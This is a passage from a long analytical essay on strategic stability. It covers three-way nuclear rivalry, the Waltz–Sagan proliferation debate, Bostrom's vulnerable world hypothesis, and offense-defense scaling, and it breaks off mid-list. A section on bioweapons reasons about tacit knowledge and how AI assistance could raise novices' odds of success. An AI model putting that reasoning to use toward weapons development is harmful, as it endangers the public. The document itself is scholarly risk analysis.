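The simplest argument against having many armed states is that every pair of them is a possible war, and *N* states form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Each state may also face any of 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1 combinations of the others as opponents.

| States | Pairs | Combinations of opponents each state might face |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 255 |

Counting pairs greatly overstates the danger, because most pairs are not hostile. By a rough count, seven of the 36 pairs among today's nine nuclear states are seriously hostile. The United States is at odds with Russia, China and North Korea, Russia with Britain and France, and India with Pakistan and China. The other 29 pairs include allies, such as Britain and France, and states with little to fight about, such as India and Israel. Even seven is arguably too many, since NATO makes Russia's disputes with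 the United States, Britain and France a single confrontation.

Mearsheimer's own figures also show that hostile relationships increased more slowly than the number of pairs of states. He counts six important hostile relationships among seven European states before the First World War, and thirteen among twelve states before the Second. The number of possible pairs roughly tripled, from 21 to 66, while the number of hostile ones roughly doubled. Even these counts probably exaggerate how common hostility was, because he included the smaller states that mattered to the coming wars and left out many that did not.

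Additional hostile pairs are dangerous because their quarrels can be connected. In 1914 a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia brought in Russia, then Germany, France and Britain. If the quarrels had been separate, most of Europe could have stayed out of a small war in the Balkans. Most of the 255 combinations are also far-fetched, but two or three realistic ones are enough for a government to make a serious mistake about whom it will have to fight.

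### Three arsenals that cannot all be large enough

Litwak divides strategic stability into arms-race stability, which means that rivals have little reason to keep building weapons, and crisis stability, which means that none of them gains by striking first. Much of the recent concern about China's nuclear build-up is about arms races.

The American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argues in *Andrew Krepinevich on how China's nuclear ambitions will change deterrence* that a system of two nuclear powers is giving way to a less stable system of three. According to *The Three Bomb Problem* in the London Review of Books, he thinks three states cannot each match the combined arsenals of the other two.

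To prove this, let the three states have *A*, *B* and *C* warheads. If the first state has at least as many as the other two combined, then *A* ≥ *B* + *C*. If the same is true of the second state, then *B* ≥ *A* + *C*. Adding these gives *A* + *B* ≥ *A* + *B* + 2*C*, which is possible only if *C* is zero. So not even two of the three states can both reach the goal unless the third has no warheads.

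It would be ruinous for three states to each try to match the other two combined. If each started with 1,000 warheads and, in every round, built up to the other two's total from the previous round, each would have 2,000 after one round, 4,000 after two and 32,000 after five. Two states trying to match each other would stay at 1,000.

But a state doesn't need parity to retaliate. Suppose each of the three has 1,000 warheads, including 300 on submarines that nobody can find, and 100 warheads are enough to do unacceptable damage to any one country. Even if two of them attack the third together and destroy everything except its submarines, it still has 300 warheads and needs only 200 to punish both. All three states can be in this position at once. A second rival doubles the number of surviving warheads each state needs, but it doesn't start an endless arms race, because building more warheads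 doesn't help anyone find the submarines.

The combined size of two rivals' arsenals matters much more to a state whose weapons an enemy can find than to one whose weapons are hidden. Suppose a state has 400 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying each one. Destroying them all would take 800 warheads. A rival with 500 couldn't do it, but two such rivals acting together could, because they would have 1,000. Mearsheimer warned that several nuclear states might overwhelm a solitary one in this way.

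Stability among three powers therefore depends partly on what each of them wants. All three can have the ability to retaliate, but they can't each match the other two combined. A government that wants to be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces before they can fire is trying to take away their ability to retaliate, which would cause conflict even between two states.

### When striking first pays

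Bostrom defines a *Type-2a vulnerability* as one in which technology gives powerful actors the ability to devastate civilisation and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, they have incentives to do so. It requires different motives from the Type-1 case of the easily made bomb. If only one in a million leaders would ever choose to launch a nuclear first strike, it would not be very alarming for a handful of leaders to have the option, but it becomes alarming when ordinary motives, such as fear of the other side, are enough to lead them to strike.

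Fear of being attacked can lead a government to strike first. Suppose it expects to lose 5 per cent of its people if it strikes first and 90 per cent if its rival does. If it cares only about its own losses, it should attack once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 5/90, or about 6 per cent. Now suppose the rival has a secure second-strike capability, so the government would lose 80 per cent of its people even if it struck first. It should then wait unless it is about 89 per cent sure that an attack is coming. In the first case, the rival can make the same calculation, and knowing this makes both sides more afraid.

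Bostrom thinks the world could easily have been in that position. Before both superpowers had secure forces, American war plans leaned more towards striking first in a crisis. Some ways of protecting weapons were themselves dangerous. For a time the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air, which was expensive and increased the risk of accidents. A field of missile silos large enough to guarantee one side's retaliation might also hold enough missiles to destroy the other side's forces. Submarines were safer, but Bostrom thinks mutual fear could easily have led to all-out war if someone had invented an easy way to track them and missile launches had been very hard to detect.

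He also includes cases in which nobody wants to cause harm. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, risking the lives of everyone on Earth, most of whom knew nothing about the race.

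A third state can make a Type-2a vulnerability worse. In the calculation above, a government that sees a 4 per cent chance of attack from its only rival should wait. If it faces two rivals, each with a separate 4 per cent chance of attacking, the chance of being attacked is nearly 8 per cent, and the government should strike if it can disarm both at once for the same 5 per cent loss. That condition is hard to meet, and a government that can disarm only one rival uses up weapons and remains exposed to the other, so a third power can also be a reason for restraint.

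Third parties can also start a crisis. Mearsheimer expected small states in Eastern Europe to try to involve the major powers in their disputes, because the side with the stronger outside ally would usually win. He pointed to Hungary, whose new prime minister was already calling for a "European solution" to Romania's treatment of its Hungarian minority. A terrorist group might attack during a confrontation, hoping that each government would blame the other.

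A third party could also take advantage of a crisis it did not start. If the United States were fighting Russia in Europe, China might see its best chance to take Taiwan. Litwak considers today's likely flashpoints more dangerous than most Cold War conflicts because Russia and China regard Ukraine and Taiwan as vital interests, whereas the superpowers mostly fought over places where they had less at stake.

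Precautions against one state can alarm another. Luchina (2025), in *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle*, lists American missile defences in South Korea, Japan and Guam among the systems that may reduce China's ability to retaliate. Some of these defences are there because of North Korea, but Chinese planners still have to consider what the systems could do in a war with China.

### Whether the United States must prepare to fight two nuclear peers

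These arguments now affect planning in Washington. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, planners in 2010 often treated China as a "lesser included" case, assuming that any force able to deter Russia could also deter China. Planners can no longer assume this because of China's build-up, and New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, has expired.

In a paper for the same think tank, Greg Weaver argues that the United States may need more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that treaty allowed. *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two Nuclear Peer Environment* (Weaver and Woolf, 2024) includes his paper and another on arms control. A congressional commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* quotes the commission's recommendation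 to "address the larger number of targets" created by China's growing forces.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "targets." American strategy includes destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons to limit the damage they could do, an approach known as counterforce. China has recently built more than 300 new missile silos, according to another Atlantic Council analysis. If planners assign two warheads to each, they need over 600 for the new silos alone, more than a third of the old treaty limit. China could raise that number by digging more silos, even if it left some of them empty.

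Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) defend the claim in the title of their paper, *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*. According to the London Review of Books, they think others have greatly exaggerated the danger of three nuclear rivals. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton criticizes counterforce, the strategy of targeting an enemy's nuclear forces. He argues that Russian and Chinese forces are too hard to destroy for the strategy to save many American lives, and that attempting it encourages an arms race and makes escalation more likely.

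An American build-up would also give Russia and China a reason to respond. A 2023 Atlantic Council brief estimates that the current approach would probably push the United States to load one or two thousand warheads from its reserves onto existing missiles and bombers, and that both countries would then feel pressure to add more of their own. A War on the Rocks article points out that neither is likely to accept an American arsenal much larger than its own. Yet Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* argues that the United States can't accept limits under which Russia and China each match it. If both are right, very few treaty limits would satisfy all three governments.

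The critics have the better argument on the number of warheads. The United States can punish two attackers without matching their combined arsenals, provided that its submarines stay hidden. China may also want reliable retaliation rather than parity. Luchina, who works at a Russian state research institute, thinks Beijing wants to convince Washington that mutual assured destruction already exists between them, and that this doesn't require equal numbers. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel quoted by Defense.info, wants an arsenal large enough that the United States "will never even dare to think about using nuclear weapons against China".

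Weaver's case is stronger for smaller attacks. If Russia or China used one nuclear weapon against American forces defending an ally, a threat to destroy Moscow or Beijing in return might not be believable, because American cities would be destroyed next. Weaver therefore wants additional options, including a nuclear-armed cruise missile launched from ships or submarines. This is mainly an argument for different weapons, though, and it would apply to a single rival too. A second rival adds the worry that weapons used in a war with one would not be available to deter the other.

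Zhou's statement is less reassuring if, as Defense.info interprets Chinese thinking, China wants to make American nuclear use unthinkable so that it can win a conventional war over Taiwan. Even perfectly secure retaliatory forces on both sides could then make that war more likely.

The three powers are also not equally hostile to one another. Luchina uses a classification by the political scientist Lowell Dittmer, in which a "stable marriage" is two states aligned against a third. Russia and China cooperate closely, and Russia has helped China build a system to warn of missile attacks. The United States might therefore have to face both at once, but there are only two hostile pairs where there could be three. The partnership may not last, and if it broke down, Chinese missiles could reach the main cities of European Russia.

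Luchina nevertheless expects this arms race to be harder to stop than the Cold War one, because a compromise now has to satisfy three governments. Russia and China trust each other enough to see little need to limit each other's forces, so neither has much reason to bring the other into talks with Washington. Brookings suggests setting aside legally binding ceilings for now and having the nuclear powers exchange information about their forces and plans. These exchanges might keep a government from building weapons for the worst case it could imagine, even if they didn't reveal exactly how many warheads its rivals had.

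## The case that the spread of nuclear weapons can be stable

Although Waltz preferred two great powers to several, he thought the world would be safer if more countries had nuclear weapons. His 1981 paper is subtitled "More May Be Better". He thought gradual spread was better than either rapid spread or none.

He found the usual fears about new nuclear states odd. No country had used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, yet experts expected the new nuclear states to use theirs against each other. He wanted to know why they would behave differently from the existing ones, and was not convinced by the reasons people gave.

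### Why a few bombs might be enough

Governments often start conventional wars because they misjudge how the fighting will go. Waltz cites Britain and France, which blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, though they thought their forces were about equal. Such hopes are hard to disprove in advance because a campaign depends on allies, morale and untried weapons. Defeat also tends to come slowly, and the losing state usually survives it.

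A government can judge the risks of war more easily when its enemy has nuclear weapons. It needs to know only that some warheads might get through and that each could wreck a city, not who would win. Whether it would lose two cities or ten hardly matters. Uncertainty about who would win has tempted many governments to fight, but Waltz thinks they are deterred when they are unsure they would survive.

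A deterrent can therefore be small. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Waltz calls such requirements absurdly high. When he was writing, more than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities and more than a quarter of Syrians in three. Since rulers want to have a country left to rule, he couldn't think of anything for which they would risk losing those cities.

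The arsenal has to survive an attack, but Waltz thinks this is easy because warheads are small and simple to move. A poor country could hide ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies suspect that it had more. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each real weapon, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 65 per cent. Even if the attacker's chance against each is 99 per cent, it still has about a one in ten chance of losing a city. During the Cuban missile crisis, American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island, but wouldn't guarantee all of them.

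An old objection holds that a threat to retaliate isn't believable, because retaliating would only invite another attack. Waltz replies that an attacker would have to be almost certain that its victim would hold back, and no government can be that certain about another. He thinks small states' threats are especially believable because these states are defending only themselves and could lose everything quickly in a conventional war. But such a threat is believable only in defense of what clearly belongs to the state making it. Nobody would expect Israel to risk national suicide to keep Hebron, so an Israeli bomb wouldn't protect the occupied territories.

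Waltz expects weak states to be more careful than strong ones, since a mistake could destroy them. He notes that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, the standard examples of irrational rulers, both backed down when foreign retaliation might have removed them from power. He also points out that NATO, an alliance of mostly rich democracies, planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war.

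Slow spread gives governments time to learn how to live with the weapons. Waltz prefers it to no spread because some threatened countries would otherwise face ruinous conventional arms races and a high risk of war. Pakistan, for example, could build a bomb instead of trying to match India's army. The United States might persuade such countries not to build nuclear weapons by guaranteeing their security, but it doesn't want to guarantee every country's security. He therefore thinks it should oppose some nuclear programmes and quietly accept others. He was right to expect slow spread, since only two more states have the bomb today than he counted in 1980.

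Waltz admits that a small nuclear state may fire its weapons. He thinks the damage would be regional, because the superpowers had been careful in their own crises and would be at least as careful in those of other countries. If he is right, an additional nuclear state mostly endangers itself and its neighbours. But if a regional nuclear war could draw in Washington or Moscow, each new nuclear state adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and Waltz offers fairly thin evidence that this couldn't happen.

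### Why more nuclear states need not mean more great powers

Waltz wants only two great powers but many nuclear states. He sees no contradiction because he doesn't think a bomb alone makes a country a great power. The United States produced about a quarter of the world's goods and the Soviet Union about half as much. A small country with a bomb had nothing like their economic or military strength.

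Waltz argues that smaller countries could not become a great power by pooling their nuclear weapons. Before 1945 a weak state could add an ally's army to its own, but in his words "nuclear forces do not add up". The quality of the warheads, missiles, detection equipment and command systems matters more than the number of weapons, so combining two modest forces gains little. Governments also won't share control, because one ally's decision to fire could get all of them destroyed. Britain and France could become part of a new great power only by merging into a single state.

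On this view, nuclear weapons make Britain or Israel dangerous to attack without changing the balance between the superpowers. The Soviet Union had to worry that a move in Europe might provoke Britain or France as well as the United States. Waltz thinks this complicated its calculations and made it more cautious.

His answer is consistent, but it weakens his case for having only two great powers. He dislikes multipolar worlds because governments misjudge which coalition they will face. If nuclear weapons make an attack foolish whoever joins in, that mistake should matter less among nuclear-armed great powers. His assurance that the world would stay bipolar also depended on no third state catching up. China already had the bomb in 1981, but he still counted it among the lesser nuclear powers. It has since become a candidate for great-power status, mainly because its economy grew.

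### The argument for more great powers

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, reach the opposite conclusion about great powers. One of their reasons is that a government has limited attention. They assume that it starts behaving in ways that lead to war only once it gives a rival some minimum share of that attention. The more independent powers it has to watch, the less attention it has for each.

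If a government divides its attention equally among the other powers, each gets a share of 1/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of powers. With two powers the share is 100 per cent, with three it is 50, and with seven it is about 17. If a quarrel becomes dangerous only when it takes up at least 20 per cent of a government's attention, seven powers would be too distracted to fight. The same reasoning applies to arms races, because a state that sees only part of a rival's build-up as aimed at it has less reason to match it.

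Their other reason is that in a world of two blocs every dispute puts the same governments on opposite sides, while shifting partnerships among several powers keep hostility from hardening. Wayman explains in *Bipolarity and War* that more governments also take neither side, and these can offer a neutral place to meet or propose a compromise that neither side could accept from its enemy. In 1968, for example, the United States and North Vietnam both accepted Paris as a place to negotiate.

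Wayman adds that such ties can make conflicts worse. Saudi Arabia's monarchy, threatened by radical Arab movements, could reduce the pressure on itself by paying for the struggle against Israel, which would improve its relations with those movements while worsening relations with Israel.

Waltz replies to Deutsch and Singer that a distracted government makes more mistakes. Their argument about attention is also stronger for slow rivalries than for crises, because a government that thinks it is about to be attacked will concentrate on the attacker however many other powers there are.

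The two sides may partly be talking about different things. Wayman separates the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. Two dominant powers can restrain their allies, so a local quarrel is less likely to turn into a general war. But if every other state belongs to one of two tight blocs, there are few neutral governments and few ties across the divide. He describes Europe in the early 1970s as having two dominant powers but loosening blocs, which would give it some of the advantages each side claims. Both sides' comparisons may be unsuited to a world of exactly three great powers. Motin (2024) argues in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that such a world is more warlike than one with two great powers or many.

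Deutsch and Singer wanted more great powers and few nuclear states, almost exactly the reverse of what Waltz wanted, so they do not support his case for nuclear spread. They thought even a multipolar world would eventually destroy itself, but that it might last longer than one divided into two tight blocs. They hoped a gradual move towards more powers would give time to build something more dependable, provided that governments could slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons.

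### Arming the weaker side

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that conflicts may be most dangerous when only one side has nuclear weapons, because that side can use them without fear of nuclear retaliation. When both sides have them, each is afraid to use them first. As nuclear weapons spread, the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear therefore rises, then falls, and reaches zero when every state is armed.

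Counting pairs of states shows why. If *n* out of *N* states have nuclear weapons, there are *n*(*N* − *n*) pairs in which only one side is armed. In a world of ten states, there are nine such pairs with one nuclear state, 25 with five, and none with ten.

This is a poor argument for letting the weapons spread at random. In a world of about 190 countries, the number of pairs in which only one country has the bomb would keep rising until about 95 countries had it. The case for selective spread is better, because most pairs of countries have no reason to fight. Selective spread would give nuclear weapons to a country that already faces a nuclear-armed enemy, as Pakistan did after India's test in 1974. But a newly armed country may have other enemies without the bomb. A bomb that made Iran equal to Israel would also give Iran an advantage over Saudi Arabia, which might then want one too.

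The fall to zero also depends on treating "unlikely" as "impossible". Suppose that a conflict between two nuclear states is a fifth as likely to become nuclear as a conflict in which only one side has nuclear weapons, and that all pairs of states are equally likely to come into conflict. Ten nuclear states form 45 pairs, so the total risk would be the same as if only one of the ten had nuclear weapons, which would leave nine unequal pairs. The wars could also be worse, because both sides would be firing nuclear weapons. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker say the evidence supports their assumption about deterrence, but by 1982 there had been few hostile pairs of nuclear states to observe.

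### Sagan's objection

Waltz and other supporters of nuclear spread tend to argue that a government will protect and control its weapons because it would be mad not to. In *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a long debate with Waltz, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that this confuses what a sensible state should do with what real states do. Governments rely on large military organisations, which follow routines, defend their budgets and often learn only after something has gone wrong. He thinks these habits are most dangerous where civilians have little control over the armed forces.

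He starts with the period when one rival has the bomb and the other is still building it. He argues that officers are more likely than civilians to believe that war is coming anyway and that it is better to fight now than later. They are trained to defeat the enemy and tend to leave the aftermath to politicians. In 1954 a study group working for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured starting a war before the Soviet Union had a large thermonuclear arsenal. President Eisenhower opposed the idea and asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and no government from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

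Sagan fears that some new nuclear states won't have a leader like Eisenhower. When he was writing, Pakistan's army had directly ruled the country for more than half its history. Pakistan's military government attacked India in 1965, when neither country had the bomb, to take Kashmir before India completed an expected build-up.

Sagan also doubts that armed forces will make their weapons hard to destroy. Shelters and new basing methods use up money that officers would rather spend on aircraft or missiles. The American navy's leaders did not want the Polaris missile submarines, and the programme's supporters had to get help from a civilian committee. The submarines became the safest part of the country's arsenal. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but, by his account, had no dependable second-strike force until the early 1980s.

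Routine can expose even a large force. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many bombers and fighters as Israel, but it parked most of them wing to wing, and its dawn patrols always ended at 7.30. The Israelis attacked at 7.45, while the pilots were at breakfast, and destroyed nearly the whole force. Such habits are a serious problem for the earlier calculation about ten hidden bombs, which assumed that each bomb's survival was independent of the others. If one careless habit reveals the location of all ten, the chance that any survive could be close to zero.

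Sagan's last worry is accidents. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and whose steps follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices can increase the risk because it makes the system more complicated.

New nuclear states have further problems. Many develop their weapons in secret, so few outsiders check the safety work, and some can't test their designs. United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's planned bomb contained so much uranium that a rifle bullet might have set it off. Neighbouring enemies also have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack is real. A leader who fears being killed in the first strike may let junior commanders fire without further orders, as Saddam Hussein did with chemical and biological weapons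 during the 1991 Gulf War. In that war, an American raid on an ammunition store caused such a large explosion that both the Soviet Union and Israel contacted Washington about it. An Iraqi officer with permission to retaliate for a nuclear attack could have mistaken the explosion for one and retaliated.

### How well Waltz can answer

Waltz had dealt with many of these worries in 1981. He doubted that civilian control was secure in the Soviet Union either, and noted that in China the army and the government were fused. He thought generals might be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like. On accidents, he argued that the older nuclear states had controlled their weapons even when the weapons were crudest and relations between the states were worst. A poor country would also need skilled scientists and engineers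 to have a bomb at all, and it would have every reason to look after it.

He thought preventive attacks achieved little. He expected Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor to make Arab governments more determined and more secretive. To stop a nuclear programme permanently, an attacker must be ready to strike again or occupy the country. Once the target may have a bomb, the attacker can't be sure of escaping retaliation. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 show that governments are still willing to launch preventive attacks while their target has no bomb. The second attack fits his warning that an attacker must be ready to strike again.

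Sagan has the stronger argument about whether states can be relied on to act in their own interests. Waltz himself blamed "fuzzy thinking" for the superpowers' enormous arsenals, and Sagan asks why similar thinking couldn't leave another state with too few protected weapons. Pointing out that every country has an incentive to be careful isn't enough.

But Sagan's examples also partly support Waltz. Civilian leaders rejected the American plans for preventive war. China's arsenal was vulnerable for well over a decade and nobody attacked it, as Waltz would expect if a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Fear of retaliation may not have been the only reason, though. In 1969 the Soviet military prepared for a possible strike on China's nuclear sites, and Sagan thinks the political leadership held back partly because the United States had put its own nuclear forces on alert.

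Sagan and Waltz propose conflicting remedies. Sagan wants small arsenals, with the warheads kept apart from the missiles and under civilian control. This makes an accident or an unauthorised launch less likely, but a few warheads in a known store are an easy target. Waltz would scatter and hide the weapons, which protects them from the enemy but puts more people in a position to lose, steal or fire one. A rich country can reduce the problem by buying submarines, but a poor one may have to choose between these dangers.

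### Groups with no country to lose

Waltz mentions terrorists mainly to make a point about states. People worry that terrorists could steal a nuclear weapon and hide it, he writes, so why should a government be unable to hide its own? The question is fair, but his argument is far from covering terrorists. A hidden bomb makes a state safer because its enemies know whose cities to threaten in return. They can't make that threat against a group that has no cities, so hiding the bomb only makes it hard to find.

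His reasoning does apply to governments that might help such a group. A ruler who handed over a bomb could not be sure of staying anonymous, and would still have a country to lose. The reasoning doesn't apply to a thief, or to an officer who gives a weapon away without his government's knowledge. Waltz thinks the factions in a civil war would have little use for a nuclear weapon because they would have no sensible target. A group that wanted to take one abroad would have a use for it.

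He also says that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be careful even in its speeches, because the victim of an anonymous attack might blame Libya and strike back. He offers this as a reason for governments to behave well, but it also means that a country could be bombed for an attack it did not carry out.

Waltz's argument relies heavily on nuclear weapons being expensive. A bomb programme takes years of steady government and a large technical staff, so he expects the most unstable regimes not to begin one. The expense keeps the number of nuclear states small and gives their rivals time to adjust. A cheap weapon that a few people could make in a rented laboratory would spread much faster, and getting one would not require a working state.

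## The case that individual power is overstated

The fear that small groups could cause a catastrophe depends on some future weapon being cheap, and on someone who obtains it being willing and able to use it. Some sceptics think hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale. Others think such weapons are much harder to make than they look, or expect defences and governments to keep up with them.

### How many people would try and succeed

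Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, breaks the danger into a series of shrinking fractions. A small share of people want to commit mass murder. Of those, a small share could make an effective biological or cyber weapon. Fewer would succeed in using it, and fewer still would end civilisation rather than cause a disaster "after which life goes on".

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is reassuring. Suppose, using Bostrom's figure, that one person in a million, or 8,000 people, wants to kill on the largest possible scale. If 1% of them are competent, 1% of competent attackers succeed, and 1% of successes end civilisation, the expected number of such catastrophes in a generation is 0.008.

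But if new tools made half of the 8,000 competent, the expected number would rise fiftyfold to 0.4, even if nobody became more violent. The last fraction is also larger for a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, which can kill 15 per cent of humanity without ending civilisation.

In an essay adapted from the book, Pinker argues that people overestimate such dangers because they judge an event likely when they can easily imagine it. He bet against Rees, who predicted, in the terms UnHerd quotes, a biological attack or accident with a million casualties. As an example of a false alarm, Pinker cites the millennium bug, which was supposed to crash computers on 1 January 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, yet many countries that had made no preparations had no problems. False alarms can also lead to deaths, as when fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of 2003.

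*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* replies that the repairs were partly justified, and that they later helped American financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of September 2001. It also points out that a clean record can mislead, because nobody survives an extinction to record it. That is true of extinction, but a catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of people would leave most people alive to remember it. The fact that no small group has caused such a catastrophe is therefore evidence about the risk from such groups, though only with the technologies they have had so far.

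Pinker's earlier work gives more reason to worry. The critique quotes him as accepting that terrorist attacks follow a power law, in which very deadly attacks are rare but not astronomically rare. Longer plots can do much more damage, but they are much more likely to fail. Suppose each extra month of preparation doubles the number of people an attack would kill and halves the chance that the plot lasts that long. An attack ten times as deadly is then ten times as rare. If better technology meant that each extra month quadrupled the toll, and the police still stopped plots at the same rate, an attack ten times as deadly would be only about three times as rare. Most deaths would then come from a few enormous attacks, and decades of smaller ones would give little warning. Pinker answers that there are too few very large attacks to estimate how likely they are. He is right, but that also means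 nobody can use the record to show that they are very unlikely.

In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), the computer security specialist Bruce Schneier accepts Pinker's evidence that violence has declined over the centuries. But he thinks it describes the average person with average technology, while the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. Violence could therefore keep falling while the risk of catastrophe rises. Schneier thinks Pinker is in effect betting that morals will improve faster than a few people's destructive power grows.

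This is the best answer to Pinker, because it holds even if people become no worse. But it depends on the power of extreme individuals growing quickly. Schneier says this power seems to be growing exponentially, but he offers no measurements.

### The missing data

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) objects to the whole debate in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had seen many people in the technology industry claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, hacking and financial crashes, but he had never seen anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

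Hanson quotes two people who doubt that individuals are becoming able to do more damage. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom on the unilateralist's curse, plotted an index of how lethal different weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

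Kelly's claim has some basis, since an arsonist in a crowded wooden city could have killed a great many people. Sandberg's comparison matters more because it explains how weapons could become far more powerful without giving individuals much more power: most of the increase went to organisations that could pay for the weapons and operate them. A commenter on Hanson's post objects that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. That is a good reason to guard existing weapons, but it doesn't show that individuals are becoming more powerful in general.

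*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* discusses Tabarrok's argument that the absence of a long-run trend in conflict deaths points to some kind of stability. It objects that the number of deaths doesn't measure the balance between attack and defence. Nuclear weapons, for example, made attacks far more destructive, but if deterrence works, they also made governments less willing to attack. Deaths could therefore stay level even if the power to kill increased a thousandfold.

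Hanson was right to ask for data, and those who say that individual power is already growing exponentially should provide it. But Bostrom's hypothesis is about possible future inventions, which past trends may not reveal, just as people could not have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of explosives drawn in 1940.

### Skills that instructions leave out

Much of the skill needed to make biological weapons is *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and teamwork and which written instructions don't convey. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that this is a major reason why biological weapons programmes have so often disappointed their funders.

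She compares large state programmes with smaller efforts, including Aum Shinrikyo's. In one of her examples, the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, received documents describing an anthrax weapon that another Soviet team had already developed. The plant still needed years of work and help from specialists who had experience with the weapon. A few people with instructions from the internet should expect far more trouble than a superpower had in copying its own work.

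Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that how a programme is organised matters as much as the talent of its scientists. People have to stay together long enough to learn from one another's mistakes, and managers have to let them share what they know. Secrecy slows this learning, because a group hiding from the police may have to split up its members, move its equipment and avoid asking outsiders for advice. Police pressure can therefore make a group less competent even if the police never find its laboratory.

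Her argument is a serious problem for models like Sotos's, which treat thousands of trained scientists as possible destroyers of civilisation. A scientist may be excellent at one step of a project and have no experience of the others. If a project has ten steps and a beginner has a 30 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is about one in 170,000.

The difficulty could shrink quickly, however. If a tutor or a machine raised the chance at each step to 60 per cent, the overall chance would rise about a thousandfold, to roughly one in 165. Makers of laboratory equipment already build some skills into machines and kits, so a technician can do work that once needed a specialist. An AI system might help with other skills by explaining why an experiment had failed, which a printed recipe can't do. Researchers have begun to test how much such help improves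 novices' work.

The remaining steps would then matter most. Suppose a project has ten steps, and beginners succeed at one of them only once in a thousand attempts. If neither machines nor AI helped with that step, excellent advice on the other nine could not raise the overall chance of success above one in a thousand. Past programmes are good evidence that documents alone were not enough, but weaker evidence about what a group could do with an adviser that answers questions at any hour. They provide little evidence about a future technique with only two steps.

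### When both sides have better tools

Many technologies that help attackers also help defenders. A biologist can use the same knowledge to alter a virus or design a vaccine, and a programmer can search for software flaws to exploit or repair. Pinker, following the physicist David Deutsch, adds that many past civilisations fell to plagues, bad weather or invaders because they lacked the knowledge to protect themselves.

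In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the balance between attack and defence often depends on how much both sides spend. They point out that a common way of describing the balance assumes it doesn't, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defence costing $1 million, $6 million should be just enough to defeat one costing $2 million. They model the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment, *A*, and the defender's, *D*. To see which side gains when both invest more, they examine how *F* changes as *A* and *D* grow in the same proportion.

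Their simplest example is about software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and that each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, with neither number above *N*, the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. In a program with 100 flaws, equal effort on both sides gives these results:

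| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the defender misses | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the tools find more than half of the flaws, further improvements help the defender, who misses fewer and fewer of them.

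The same thing can happen when an army invades. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one attacking division, and each defending division destroys two attacking ones. If both sides have two divisions, the defender has to spread them along the whole border, at a fifth of a division per point. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points, loses 40 per cent of both, and gets the equivalent of 1.2 divisions through. If both sides have five divisions, the defender has half a division at every point and stops the attack completely. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

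They give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop nearly any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
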